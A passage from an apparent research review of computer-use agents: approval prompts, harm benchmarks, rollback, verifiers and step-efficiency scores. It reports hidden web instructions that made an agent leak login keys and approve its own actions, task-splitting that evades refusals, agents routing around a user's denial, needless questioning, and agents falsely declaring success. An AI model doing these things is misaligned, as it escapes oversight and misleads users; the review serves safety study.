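The judging model receives the proposed action and the history of the task. Under its instructions, it should ask the user if the action could affect safety, security or other people, be hard to undo, or alter important data or privacy, or if it is unsure. Submitting a form, sending an email, making a purchase and typing sensitive information all require approval, but a click that only changes the focus does not. On the expense form, the agent should therefore be able to click into all three fields without approval but have to stop at Submit. The instructions are less clear about code that creates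 files, which they list as an example both of actions that need approval and of actions that don't.

Mozannar and colleagues tested the whole system on 24 adversarial scenarios, including phishing pages and web pages with hidden instructions for the agent. None of the attacks succeeded with the default settings. When the researchers disabled the protections, hidden instructions got the agent to leak private login keys. They also got it to log into its own control page and approve its own actions, so an approval step is useful only if the agent can't access it.

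These results reflect the combined layers of protection more than ActionGuard itself. In three scenarios, the agent asked for permission to read a private file, but the read would have failed anyway because the agent was running in a sealed environment without that file. In another, it printed the system's stored settings as instructed, and no secret keys leaked only because the environment held none. None of the paper's evaluations measured how often the judging model correctly classifies ordinary clicks, which a designer would need to know to estimate $d$ and $f$.

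A study with 12 users gives some idea of which approval requests people find reasonable. Each participant supervised three tasks at once, one of them a pizza order. Six thought it unnecessary to approve adding an item to the cart, since they saw little risk in it. Several wanted approvals for payments, and individual participants mentioned emails and subscriptions. Two preferred more approvals than strictly necessary. Participants disagreed about the same prompt, so no fixed setting would have satisfied them all.

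Three participants also disliked having to approve a new plan just after they had asked for the change. Four wanted a third option besides approve and reject. If the agent is about to order the right pizza in the wrong size, the user can't tell it what to fix by rejecting the order.

### Agents that choose when to ask

ActionGuard sits outside the agent. An alternative is to train the agent itself to recognise when to ask the user. *VeriOS* (Wu, Qu and colleagues, 2025) does this for four kinds of situation: something has gone wrong on the device, the instructions lack information, several options fit the request, or the next action is sensitive, such as giving an app access to the user's location. In each case the agent asks the user a question and uses the answer to choose its next action.

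Wu and colleagues contrast this with OS-Kairos, an agent that hands control to a person when its confidence falls below a threshold. Given the inequality, that rule seems incomplete because confidence is an estimate of $p$ and doesn't measure $L$. For example, an agent can be 99% sure about a large payment and still have good reason to ask the user.

VeriOS's largest trained model chose the right next action on 73.8% of test screenshots, compared with 54.0% for the best untrained model. Much of the gain came from situations with incomplete instructions, where the score rose from 21.4% to 73.2%. On sensitive actions, the trained model scored 94.1%, compared with 81.5% for the best untrained model, GPT-4o. The percentages imply only about 27 sensitive screenshots, so this difference amounts to three or four of them. On normal screens, the trained model scored 70.1%, slightly below the best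 untrained model's 72.0%. The test scores one screen at a time, so it doesn't show whether the agent would ask the user too often during a long task.

An agent that asks often does not necessarily ask at the right time. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested tool-using agents in cases where a tool returned a shortened list and another record also matched the user's request. Mistral Large 3 carried out only 8% of clear instructions and Gemini 3.8 Flash only 23%, because they asked needless questions instead. Yet with the shortened list, these agents went ahead at their usual rate. In terms of the inequality, they had a high $f$ without a high $d$. Qwen3.5-27B often mentioned the problem too late. In 63% of the runs where it went ahead with a cancellation under one version of the shortened list, it told the user about the other matching record in its final message, after the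 cancellation had gone through.

Commercial platforms tend to build the pause into the surrounding software. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes two forms in Amazon's Bedrock Agents. With "user confirmation", a person approves or rejects the proposed action. With "return of control", the person can change the details or add information before the action runs, which is close to the third option that Magentic-UI's users wanted. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, notes that two coding tools, GitHub's Copilot CLI and OpenAI's Codex, separate a single approval from permission for a whole session or longer. Session-wide approval avoids many prompts, but the user grants it before seeing most of the actions it covers. If a GUI agent had permission to "click buttons in the browser", for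 example, it could click on a payment page as well as in a date picker.

### Harm under ordinary instructions

Much safety research looks at malicious users or at attackers who plant instructions on a web page, but agents also cause harm when the user's request is ordinary. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) introduces OS-BLIND, a set of 300 desktop tasks with harmless-looking instructions. In 159 tasks, the danger comes from something in the environment, such as a phishing page or a deceptive pop-up. In the other 141, carrying out the request causes the harm, as when the user asks the agent to forward a document that contains confidential passwords.

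Claude 4.5 Sonnet caused harm in 73.0% of the tasks, Claude 4.5 Opus in 48.0%, and open-source agents in more than 90%. These figures are high partly because Ding and colleagues ran each task three times and counted it as harmful if the agent did harm in any run. Opus caused harm in all three runs on 89 tasks, or about 30%. The tasks are also deliberately dangerous, so the figures describe how agents respond to a hazard, not how often users will meet one. All of these models date from 2025 or early 2026, and newer ones may do better.

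The timing of refusals matters for irreversible actions. When the Claude models refused, they almost always did so at the first step, before opening the document or seeing the page where the harm would occur. Once they had started a task, they rarely reconsidered. In several tasks, Opus read abusive text and sent it on anyway. In tasks with malicious setup scripts, both Claude models relied on the accompanying instructions and ran the scripts without reading them, although printing a script to the screen would have taken one turn and changed nothing.

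Dividing the work between models increased harm. When Sonnet operated the screen for a separate planner in CoAct-1, the share of harmful tasks rose from 73.0% to 92.7%. Ding and colleagues traced much of this increase to how the planner splits up requests. For 43 tasks that Sonnet had originally refused, they gave it the planner's list of subtasks in place of the user's request, and harm rose from 27.9% to 79.1%. "Type the username" looks harmless if the model isn't told that the task is a bank transfer on a suspicious site. A judge that decides whether to ask the user should therefore be given the original request as well as the next action.

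Extra safeguards helped unevenly. On 50 tasks where Opus had always caused harm, a written instruction to look out for harmful actions cut its harm rate to 50%, but the same instruction only lowered Sonnet's from 98% to 84%. The monitoring system MirrorGuard cut one open-source agent's rate from 100% to 24% on the same tasks, but it also refused 17 of 36 ordinary OSWorld tasks. If a check before each action had a false-alarm rate that high, the right side of the earlier example would rise from 1.49 to about 5.6.

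Users have reported harm outside the laboratory, although mostly from agents that work with files and commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. Weaknesses in the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, often called "YOLO mode". In 31, the user saw a prompt that didn't explain what the command would do, so at least a few cases involved both. These reports can't show how often agents go wrong overall, but they do show that users may not check an agent's actions even when the system has an approval step.

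### When users stop reading the prompts

The users in those reports faced hundreds of prompts per session, and many chose to allow every action without being asked. Others keep the prompts on but approve them without reading, a problem called approval fatigue. The *Singapore Consensus* reports that Anthropic and Perplexity both identify approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. It also cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attackers who deliberately tire the user out or disguise a harmful action with a harmless-sounding summary.

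Asking users for approval does not reliably stop harmful actions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants approved 371 of 745 prompts for actions that went beyond what the task required. The approval rate ranged from 40.3% to 66.8% across three ways of handling permissions. It was highest where users had written their own permission rules, but that figure covers only the actions those rules sent to a prompt, so it doesn't show that writing rules made people careless. The analysis also doesn't track whether people grew less careful over time, so it doesn't measure fatigue.

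At those rates, users caught between a third and 60% of the excessive actions. With $d$ in that range, the check in the earlier example would still be worth making when an error would lose 500 turns. It would no longer be worth making if the user caught fewer than about 15% of errors, which is plausible for someone who approves everything by habit.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a system that asks the user more often can be less safe. Suppose two of the day's actions would cause serious losses, and two guards both flag them. The first guard sends five prompts in total, and the user reads them carefully enough to catch 80% of errors. The second sends 500, and the user catches 20%. On average, the user stops 1.6 of the two errors with the first guard and 0.4 with the second. These catch rates are invented, and the paper's own results come from modelling, not from observing people.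 The direction of the effect is plausible, but the results don't establish a safe number of prompts per day.

The usual approach is for the agent to ask only before consequential actions. The Magentic-UI study offers some support for this: participants objected to approving cart additions but wanted to approve payments. Some also said they felt comfortable leaving the agent to work in the background because it would stop before consequential actions. That would help with the problem Pu and colleagues found, where users watched their agents just to catch mistakes. But the approach depends on correctly identifying which actions are consequential. If the model making that judgment fails to flag a payment button, a user who isn't watching won't catch the mistake either.

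*Let the Agent Do It?* argues that a system shouldn't take repeated approvals to mean that the user wants it to allow the same action in future, because they may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver. When a user denies an action, agents look for another way to do the same thing. A user who refuses a click on Submit would want the refusal to cover a script that submits the same form.

Better prompts could raise the share of errors that users catch. The prompts in the file reports showed a command such as `python3 setup.py`, from which a user can't tell what the script does. "Click at (812, 644)" would be just as uninformative. A useful prompt for the expense form would give the amount, the account code and the recipient, and say whether the user can withdraw the claim later. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends showing in the prompt whether an action is recoverable. Neither that study nor the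 analysis of file reports tested whether such prompts lead to better decisions.

### Backtracking and rollback

An agent needs fewer checks before it acts if it can return to an earlier state. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes between rolling back the agent's context, which is the record of what it has seen and decided, and rolling back the outside world. The system can always cut the context back to an earlier point because it is data, but it can restore the outside world only as far as the agent's actions can be undone.

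*BEAP-AGENT* (Lu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) treats a task as a search through a tree of screens. The agent follows one path, and if it reaches a dead end, it returns to the nearest earlier screen with an untried option. It can go back several steps at once, which helps when the agent notices an error late, as GTA1 often did. A component called the Tracker decides when to go back and checks the screen to see whether the return worked. The agent also records the failed path so it doesn't repeat it.

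On OSWorld, the agent backtracked in 35.8% of tasks and got back to a valid state in 65.5% of its attempts, taking an average of 2.72 steps. Its success rate was 28.2%, compared with 26.3% without backtracking. The difference is about seven tasks out of 369, which could be chance. The experiment used older models, so it is weak evidence of how much a current agent would gain.

This kind of backtracking works through the interface, and Lu and colleagues define a state by the configuration of the page. It can therefore undo a wrong menu choice but not a sent message, even if the agent returns to the right page. *PrecogUI* (2026) describes another GUI agent, whose recovery method uses buttons such as Back, Close and Home and compares the result with a saved screenshot. The paper limits the method to reversible tasks and says that a deployed system should ask the user before irreversible actions.

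Restoring a virtual machine snapshot recovers files, settings and open programs, but it can create a new danger if the agent has already affected something outside the machine. Suppose the agent pays an invoice and then damages a spreadsheet. Restoring a snapshot from before the payment repairs the spreadsheet, but the local records then show the invoice as unpaid even though the bank has sent the money. If the system has also rolled back the agent's context, the agent may pay again. To prevent this, the system has to keep a record of outside actions that the rollback doesn't erase.

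Yang and colleagues' TaskVM keeps such a record. In one example, the user wants to postpone a briefing by a day, which means changing the calendar and the team announcement but leaving a flight booking alone. The user can specify what should change and what should stay the same. If the user later asks for a rollback, TaskVM plans it from the actions it has completed. The plan separates the effects it can reverse through the interface, those it can offset with actions such as a cancellation note, and those it can't undo. The user sees this plan before the rollback begins.

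In an automated test, TaskVM restored the earlier state in 4 of the 6 trials that called for it. Two ordinary agents running the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had no restore command and failed in all such trials (3 for one agent, 5 for the other). TaskVM also met all the requirements in 21 of 36 tasks, compared with 18 for the better of the other two agents. It took about 2.2 times as long as that agent, partly because it runs checks on fresh screenshots.

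Yang and colleagues then had 37 people use TaskVM and a chat interface to supervise recordings of the same agent behaviour. Eleven people used rollback with TaskVM and two with the chat interface. On a seven-point scale, participants rated their control over recovery at 5.56 with TaskVM and 4.63 with chat, and their trust at 5.54 and 4.36. But the same share of their own interventions, 12 of 35, met the immediate target with each interface. The extra trust could lead people to check less.

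An agent can reduce the need for both rollback and prompts by leaving irreversible actions until last. To postpone the briefing, it can update the calendar and draft the announcement before sending anything. Until it sends the announcement, it can undo most mistakes in a few turns. The user can then review the new date, the finished text and the list of recipients in a single prompt, before anyone else has seen them.

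## Automatic checks before, during and after a task

Users can't approve every click, only some actions such as payments, so most of an agent's actions go unchecked unless the agent or the software around it checks them. Automatic checks can cover far more actions than a person can, but they add time and often rely on a model that makes the same mistakes as the agent.

### How much agents check on their own

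Agents do little checking by default. In *OSWorld 2.0*, verification made up 9.8% of agents' activity, and recovery and repair together less than 7%. These shares don't show how much checking the tasks needed, but they fit the benchmark's finding that agents usually stopped too early.

Stopping too early often produces a false stop, an attempt that the agent declares successful but the benchmark's checker marks as failed. Some benchmark tasks contain errors, so some attempts counted as false stops actually succeeded.

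Training can make agents check more often. Qwen-UI-Agent was trained with online reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks in a live environment and the behaviour that leads to success is strengthened. Afterwards, runs with a verification action rose by 14.7% and false stops fell by 11.2%. The first figure would mean about one more run in seven if it is in percentage points, but both effects could be much smaller if the figures are relative changes.

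The agent also changed something by command and then inspected the result on the screen in 52.4% of runs, up from 40.2%. This is a better check than relying on the command to report an error. Training may have improved the agent's other skills too, so the extra checks don't necessarily explain the fall in false stops.

### Scoring every available action

In the phone agent that Dai, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *V-Droid*, describe, checking replaces the usual way of choosing an action. V-Droid doesn't have a model write the next action. It lists the actions available on the screen and has a model score each one:

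1. A program reads the accessibility tree and lists every element that the agent can tap, hold, scroll or edit. It adds six actions that are always available, such as going back or declaring the task complete.
2. For each candidate, the program builds a prompt containing the goal, a record of earlier steps and the contents of the screen. The prompt ends by asking whether this action would help complete the task.
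3. A small verifier model, based on Llama-3.1-8B, processes these prompts in parallel. It scores each action from the probabilities it gives to the first word of its answer, such as "Yes" or "No".
4. The controller performs the action with the highest score. If the action needs details, such as text to type, another model call supplies them first.
5. GPT-4 adds a summary of the step to the record.

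V-Droid scores about 50 candidate actions per step. This is practical because the prompts are almost identical until the final question, so prefix caching avoids most of the computation. On a single A100 graphics processor, choosing an action took 1.4 seconds with caching and 7.1 seconds without it.

The verifier needs special training, since the untrained Llama model completed no tasks at all. Dai and colleagues paired the correct action at each step, $a^+$, with each incorrect one, $a^-$, and trained the model to minimise

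$$L = -\log \sigma\bigl(\tau(a^+) - \tau(a^-)\bigr),$$

where $\tau$ is the score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the correct action scores well above the incorrect one.

V-Droid completed 59.5% of the 116 tasks in AndroidWorld, a phone benchmark on which people complete about 80%. In a smaller experiment, three versions of the agent learned from the same 1,100 steps. The version that scored actions completed 47.4% of tasks, the one that picked from a numbered list 35.8%, and the one that wrote out its action 27.4%. This is good evidence that a small model judges actions better than it writes them, although part of the advantage comes from the pairing, which turns each step into many training examples.

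An average step took 4.3 seconds. Scoring took 0.44 seconds, or about a tenth of the step, whereas GTA1's judge took over a fifth of that agent's time. GPT-4's summary took most of the rest, at 3.03 seconds. Using simple rules instead of GPT-4 made the summary almost instant, but the success rate fell to 46.1%.

V-Droid always performs the highest-scoring action, even if every score is low. The score measures how helpful an action is but doesn't account for how serious a mistake would be. On the expense form, Submit could easily score highest while the Amount field contains the wrong figure.

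The spread of the scores gives some warning of errors, because the chosen action is more likely to be wrong when several actions score about the same. In the last two rounds of training, a threshold on this spread separated right steps from wrong ones with 71% to 76% accuracy. Dai and colleagues used the threshold to decide which training steps people should review. An agent could also use it to decide when to ask the user, but those decisions would often be wrong.

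### Testing an action against rules

A check can also block an action outright. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Mobile GUI Agent via Logic-based Action Verification*, present VeriSafe Agent, which turns the user's request into logical rules and tests actions before the app carries them out. For the expense form, a rule might be:

`ClaimForm(date = 4 March, amount = 42.50, code = Travel) → Submit`

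The agent may press Submit only if all three conditions hold. If the agent has entered the amount in the date field, the conditions don't all hold, so the system blocks the click and reports the failed conditions to the agent.

The app's developer first has to define states such as `ClaimForm` and attach a short function to each relevant button. When the agent presses the button, and before the app acts on the press, this function reports the state the press would produce. Lee and colleagues estimate that this takes 5 to 10 lines of code per state.

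GPT-4o then translates the request into rules. A program checks their syntax, a second model call translates them back into ordinary language, and a third compares that translation with the original request. These calls come at the start of the task. Testing an action afterwards mostly means comparing values, so it should add little delay. Text is an exception because the system accepts wording that is similar enough in meaning. This allows it to match "Jan 01" with "January 1st", but it could also accept a wrong name that is similar to the right one.

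Some mismatches are expected, as when an agent buying three apples presses a plus button and the quantity passes through one and two. At ordinary steps, the system therefore only warns the agent about a mismatch, and lets the action through if the agent repeats it. At a critical step, such as pressing Submit, it blocks the action until every condition holds.

Lee and colleagues tested the method on 300 instructions in 18 apps. Half were paired with a sequence of actions that fulfilled them. For the other half, the researchers changed a detail of the instruction so that the sequence no longer matched, for instance by asking for newly released books instead of top-selling ones. Accuracy ranged from 94.3% to 98.33%, with one missed mismatch and four false alarms in the best result. By comparison, a model that predicted the effect of each action wrongly flagged 60% of the correct sequences in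 the more complex tasks.

Alarms would be less reliable in ordinary use, where errors should be rarer than in the test set, in which half the examples contained one. In the best result, 97% of alarms were real. With the same rates of missed errors and false alarms, only about two-thirds would be real if 5% of tasks contained an error.

The accuracy also depends on good state definitions. The researchers couldn't change the code of commercial apps, so they labelled the screens by hand, and real developers might leave out an important condition. Another weakness is that the agent marks which actions are critical. If it doesn't mark Submit as critical, it gets only a warning, which it can override by pressing the button again. Setting the label in the app, as ActionGuard's developers do for some types of action, would prevent this.

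### Calling a larger model when the agent gets stuck

During a task, a system can save time by using a small model to act and calling a large one when something seems to be going wrong. In *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents*, Wei, Ni and colleagues (2026) call this a step-level cascade. They use two small text classifiers to monitor the run and determine when to call the large model.

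After every step, the Stuck Monitor reads the agent's recent reasoning and actions and estimates the probability that the agent has stopped making progress, for example because it keeps clicking the same button. If the probability passes a threshold, the large model chooses the next action.

The Milestone Monitor detects when the agent has finished a meaningful part of the task, so it also takes the user's request as input. At each such point, a stronger model receives the request, the steps since the last approved milestone, and screenshots from the start and end of those steps. It judges whether the steps advance the goal and whether the screen shows the intended result. If so, the small model continues; otherwise, the large model takes over. This check targets drift, where each action looks reasonable but the agent is no longer pursuing the user's goal, for example because it opened last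 year's claim.

On held-out data, the Stuck Monitor found 92.0% of stuck steps, and 91.0% of its alarms were correct. The Milestone Monitor found only 64.9% of milestones, and 59.4% of its detections were correct. Its overall accuracy was higher, at 94.1%, because most steps aren't milestones. GPT-5.2 supplied the labels for both monitors, and a second run of GPT-5.2 reproduced only about 77% of the milestones.

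| Benchmark | Models | Success | Cost per task | Time per request | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | EvoCUA-8B alone | 43.3% | $0.022 | 2.6 s | 30.9 |
| OSWorld | Kimi K2.5 alone | 60.1% | $0.132 | 8.3 s | 22.4 |
| OSWorld | EvoCUA-8B with Kimi K2.5 | 58.2% | $0.051 | 4.5 s | 25.2 |
| OSWorld | Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone | 58.1% | $0.881 | 6.4 s | 25.4 |
| OSWorld | EvoCUA-8B with Sonnet 4.5 | 55.4% | $0.224 | 4.1 s | 26.2 |
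| WebArena | GPT-5.2 alone | 60.1% | $0.335 | 19.6 s | 9.9 |
| WebArena | AgentTrek-32B with GPT-5.2 | 58.8% | $0.208 | 13.4 s | 12.0 |

*WebArena is a benchmark of browser tasks.*

The largest savings Wei and colleagues report are 74.6% in cost, for EvoCUA-8B paired with Sonnet, and 45.8% in delay, for EvoCUA-8B paired with Kimi. The Kimi pair cut cost by 61.4% and completed about seven fewer tasks than Kimi alone.

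The delay figure is also per request, and the cascades usually took more steps. Multiplying time per request by steps gives a rough total of 113 seconds per task for the Kimi pair and 186 for Kimi alone, or 39% less time for the pair. The same calculation for WebArena gives a 17% reduction, although each request was 32% faster.

Choosing a cheaper large model can save even more. Using Kimi throughout instead of Sonnet, without monitors, cut the cost by 85% and completed slightly more tasks. The cascade is most useful when a user has already chosen the best affordable large model.

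Triggering checks by events worked better than checking every few steps. On WebArena, the cascade completed 58.8% of tasks at $0.21 each, compared with 52.5% at $0.24 for the best fixed interval. The browser tasks took only about ten steps, so a check at a fixed interval could easily come just before an important action or too long after it.

### Requiring evidence before the agent stops

*Knowing When to Stop, Recover, and Search* (Han, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes VLAA-GUI, a desktop agent with a completeness verifier. At the start, the agent writes one to three success criteria that it can check on the screen. It reviews them at every step and can propose to stop only when it judges that the screen satisfies all of them. A separate call to the same model then checks the original request against the current screenshot and recent history. The run ends as complete only if this check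 also finds the task complete.

The judge's instructions require explicit evidence. To confirm an 11-point font, for example, the number must appear on the screen or in the recorded output of a command; text that merely looks small is not enough. A saved file or sent email also needs visible confirmation. If the judge accepts the claim but adds that it is "not sure", the system treats this as a rejection.

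In one task, the user wanted a presentation's slide numbers in red. The agent changed one master slide, which is a template for other slides, and tried to stop. The judge rejected the result because the number was still grey and the file was unsaved. The agent then searched for instructions, learned that a presentation can have several master slides, and found another one. It changed both and tried to stop again, but the file was still unsaved. The judge accepted the result only after the agent pressed Ctrl+S to save the file.

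Han and colleagues measured the verifier's effect on 361 OSWorld tasks by removing it from the full system.

| Model and step budget | False stops without verifier | False stops with verifier | Change in success from adding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, 100 steps | 105 | 91 | +2.9 points |
| Sonnet 4.6, 50 steps | 98 | 86 | +2.6 points |
| Sonnet 4.6, 15 steps | 73 | 63 | +2.5 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash, 100 steps | 102 | 100 | +1.4 points |
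| Gemini 3 Flash, 50 steps | 97 | 72 | −2.9 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash, 15 steps | 63 | 28 | −11.3 points |

A change of less than three points is about ten tasks or fewer, so any one of these changes could be due to chance. The three similar gains with Sonnet make a small benefit for that model more plausible. The effect was larger on Windows Agent Arena, where Gemini 3 Flash with 100 steps completed 61.0% of tasks with the verifier and 51.3% without it.

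The 15-step result for Gemini shows that counting only the false stops a verifier prevents can be misleading. The verifier prevented 35 false stops, but correct completion claims also fell from about 194 to 150, judging by the reported accuracy of the agent's claims. Han and colleagues attribute the lost successes to the steps used for checking. Some of these runs may have completed the task but had too few steps left to verify it, while others may never have completed it.

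On 60 of the tasks, adding the verifier to a basic version of the agent raised the average number of actions from 16.8 to 27.3 and the average number of model calls from 28 to at least 89. Success rose from 65.1% to 67.2%, a gain of about one task.

With the verifier and a 100-step budget, the agent still wrongly declared success at the end of 91.9% of the tasks it failed with Sonnet and 86.2% of those it failed with Gemini.

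### When a verifier misses what the agent missed

A judge that uses the same model and screenshot as the agent is likely to share its misunderstandings. *CANDID* (Lee and Choi, 2026), a study of small agents that run on local hardware, adapted VLAA-GUI's verifier to Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B and had the model judge its own claims to have completed a task. The model accepted the claim in 95 of 112 failed runs and 113 of 117 successful ones.

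The verifier therefore rarely refused to let a successful run end, but it also caught few false stops. These counts are only a rough measure of its judgement, since the verifier may have made a run succeed by sending the agent back to work. The average success rate was 34.2% with the verifier and 35.3% without it, so it didn't help this model overall.

Better evidence can help when a better model isn't available. A screenshot of a spreadsheet may look right while the saved file is wrong, so the agent can reopen the file or read it with a command. The cascade's monitors also lack evidence because they read only the agent's text. If the agent writes that it has entered the amount, neither can detect that the field is empty. The milestone check uses screenshots, but it runs only if the Milestone Monitor triggers it.

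When an agent proposes to stop, CANDID tests its confidence by sampling four more answers from the same screen, and ends the run only if all of them agree. With OpenCUA-7B and a 100-step limit, this check reduced false stops from 241 to 172 per run of the benchmark and raised success from 26.1% to 30.6%. A majority vote reduced false stops only to 232, since most of the samples usually shared the agent's mistake.

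The rule prevented 70 false stops, but only about 16 more tasks succeeded. Runs that reached the step limit rose from 19 to 65. An agent that runs out of steps may still be better than one that wrongly reports success, because the user knows that the work needs attention. But running to the limit also takes longer and gives the agent more chances to cause side effects.

### Telling an agent about an error doesn't repair it

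The small agents often repeated an action after learning that it had failed. When Lee and Choi warned Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B that it was in a loop, it repeated exactly the same action 61.5% of the time. After the verifier rejected a completion claim, the agent again declared the task done 73.4% of the time. In one case, after repeatedly failing to turn on a switch, it wrote a reflection that said only to turn on the switch.

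CANDID avoids this by removing the repeated action from the agent's options. If the agent seems to be repeating itself and the model confirms that it is stuck, the system samples four possible next actions, discards those that match the loop and chooses from the rest. Together with the agreement rule for stopping, this raised the model's success rate from 35.3% to 38.8%, averaged over five runs, and increased the time per task by 10%. When the system instead sampled several actions at every step, the success rate fell to 23.5%.

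Agents can also learn to repair mistakes. Dai and colleagues trained V-Droid on screens it might reach after a wrong action, where the right move was to undo it by going back or clearing the text. This raised success from 52.2% to 59.5% and lengthened the average run from 10.3 to 11.6 steps. They had to keep these examples to about 2.5% of the training data, because the agent kept pressing Back when there were too many.

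Specific feedback makes it easier for an agent to correct its errors. VeriSafe Agent, for example, can report that a restaurant booking must be before 7 p.m. With this feedback, a GPT-4o agent completed 90% to 130% more tasks, while feedback from general model reviewers led to no additional completions. VLAA-GUI's verifier also identifies what is missing, but the agent may not know how to supply it. On the 60 OSWorld tasks, adding web search and a loop breaker to the verifier reduced the number of actions per task from 27.3 to 19.7 and raised the success rate to 77.2%.

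A false alarm can also lead the agent to repeat an action that worked. Suppose the agent successfully submits an expense claim, but the portal returns to an empty form without a confirmation message. A strict verifier would judge the task unfinished, and the agent might then submit the expense again. When an irreversible action leaves no confirmation, the agent should therefore check whether it worked before trying anything else, in this case by looking at the list of filed claims.

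## How step-efficiency scores are calculated and what they reward

A check that needs its own turn adds to an agent's step count. If a benchmark measures efficiency by counting steps, that turn usually lowers the score as much as a wrong click would, even if it prevents a false stop.

### The Weighted Efficiency Score

Abhyankar and colleagues combine success and step count in a single number, the Weighted Efficiency Score (WES). For each task $t$, let $r_t$ be 1 if the agent succeeds and 0 if it fails, let $h_t$ be the number of steps in a human solution, and let $a_t$ be the number the agent takes. Over $n$ tasks, the first part of the score is

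$$\text{WES}^+ = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} r_t\,\frac{h_t}{a_t}.$$

A success in the human number of steps earns 1, a success in twice as many earns 0.5, and a failure earns nothing. The second part lowers the score of agents that spend many steps on tasks they don't complete:

$$\text{WES} = \text{WES}^+\left(1 - \frac{\bar a_{\text{fail}}}{S}\right),$$

where $\bar a_{\text{fail}}$ is the average number of steps on failed tasks and $S$ is the step budget.

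Abhyankar and colleagues applied WES to published OSWorld runs from 16 agent configurations. In 2025, Agent S2 with Gemini 2.5 came first. It completed 41.4% of the tasks, but its WES was 15.6% against human solutions counted in single actions and 9.6% against those counted in groups of actions.

Suppose two agents attempt ten tasks, each of which takes a person five steps, with a budget of 50 steps per task. Agent A works quickly, and Agent B checks its work.

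| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Successful tasks | 8, in 6 steps each | 9, in 10 steps each |
| Failed tasks | 2, in 6 steps each | 1, in 12 steps |
| WES⁺ | 0.8 × 5/6 = 0.67 | 0.9 × 5/10 = 0.45 |
| Failure multiplier | 1 − 6/50 = 0.88 | 1 − 12/50 = 0.76 |
| WES | 0.59 | 0.34 |

B fails half as often as A, but its score is little more than half of A's. That ranking suits a user who can easily spot and redo a failed task, but not one who is using the agent to pay invoices.

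### Why checking lowers the score

The human solutions list the fewest steps a person would need, so they contain no optional checks. Any turn B uses to confirm its work counts as waste.

If checking adds $c$ steps to a run of $a$ steps and raises the success rate from $p$ to $p'$, it improves WES⁺ only if

$$\frac{p'}{p} > 1 + \frac{c}{a}.$$

One extra step per task would improve Agent A's WES⁺ only if it raised the success rate from 80% to over 93%. Four extra steps would have to raise the rate above 133%, so a four-step check could not improve the score, however many errors it caught.

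A check also lowers the score most for the most efficient agents. Adding one step to a perfect five-step run lowers its credit from 1 to 0.83, while adding one to a 25-step run on the same task lowers it only from 0.20 to 0.19.

Checks that happen inside a turn don't lower this score. Agent S2's reflection and GTA1's judge both make every turn much longer without adding a step. Abhyankar and colleagues intend the score to approximate total running time, but it doesn't account for these large differences in turn length.

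### How failures affect the score

The failure multiplier rewards an agent for failing quickly, whatever the reason. Agent A would score 0.59 whether it recognised that it couldn't complete two tasks and told the user, or submitted two wrong expense claims and declared success. If it had noticed the mistakes and spent 30 steps on each task trying unsuccessfully to fix them, its score would have fallen to 0.27.

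Some penalty of this kind is defensible, since a user would usually prefer an agent to give up after a minute than after an hour. But the multiplier uses the average length of failed runs and ignores how many there are. Suppose an agent completes nine of ten tasks in five steps each and uses all 50 steps on the tenth before failing. The multiplier is then zero, and so is the agent's WES. If the agent had also given up on one of the other nine tasks after one step, its average failure would be shorter and its WES would rise to 0.39.

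The score also depends on the step budget, which Abhyankar and colleagues set to each agent's own limit, from 15 to 100 steps. They consider this the fairest policy, since an agent with a higher limit may take more steps on a task. A failure that uses the whole budget gets a multiplier of zero at any limit. But when an agent stops by itself, a larger budget lowers the penalty for the same failure. With identical behaviour, B would score 0.09 under a budget of 15 and 0.40 under a budget of 100.

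Some of the published rankings are odd. GPT-4o, using screenshots and the accessibility tree, had a slightly higher WES than InfantAgent (8.5% versus 8.4%), even though it completed only 10.9% of tasks and InfantAgent completed 35.0%. Unless GPT-4o often needed fewer steps than the human solutions, its failed runs must have averaged no more than about 3 of its 15 permitted steps. It therefore probably ranked higher in large part because it ended failed runs early.

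### The claim of "2.7 to 4.3 times more steps"

Abhyankar and colleagues' claim about unnecessary steps rests on dividing a success rate by a WES. Both numbers come from Agent S2 with Gemini 2.5: 41.4 divided by 15.6 is about 2.7, and 41.4 divided by 9.6 is about 4.3. The ratio can be written as

$$\frac{\text{success rate}}{\text{WES}} = \frac{\text{success rate}}{\text{WES}^+}\times\frac{1}{1-\bar a_{\text{fail}}/S}.$$

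The first factor is the harmonic mean of the ratio of agent steps to human steps on each completed task. The second factor depends only on failed tasks and the budget. In the ten-task example, Agent B scores 2.6, although it used exactly twice as many steps as the human on every task it completed.

The paper says its results include each agent's failure multiplier, but the table omits it, so readers can't separate the two factors. If Agent S2's failed runs averaged 25 of their 50 allowed steps, the figure of 2.7 would mean that its successful runs took only about 1.3 times as many steps as a human. If the failed runs averaged 10 steps, it would mean that the successful runs took about 2.1 times as many.

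Direct comparisons with people support the claim that agents take extra steps, though often fewer than these numbers suggest. In a validation study for *ComponentBench*, Guan and colleagues found that agents took 1.27 to 3.02 times as many steps as people. Zhao and colleagues found that agents using only the screen took 1.07 to 1.50 times as many steps as people on the *MAS-Bench* phone tasks they completed. Because the tasks and human baselines differ, these ranges can't be used to correct the OSWorld figure.

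### Scoring against a shared step budget

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *MMBench-GUI*, use a metric that needs no human baseline. They call it both "Efficiency–Quality Area" and "Efficiency-Quality-Aware" (EQA). The agent works through $N$ tasks in a fixed order, with a shared budget of $T_{\max} = N\,t_{\max}$ steps, where $t_{\max}$ is the limit for one task. Let $T_k$ be the total number of steps used on the first $k$ tasks and $S_k$ the number of those tasks completed. At any fraction $u$ of the shared budget, the share of tasks completed so far is

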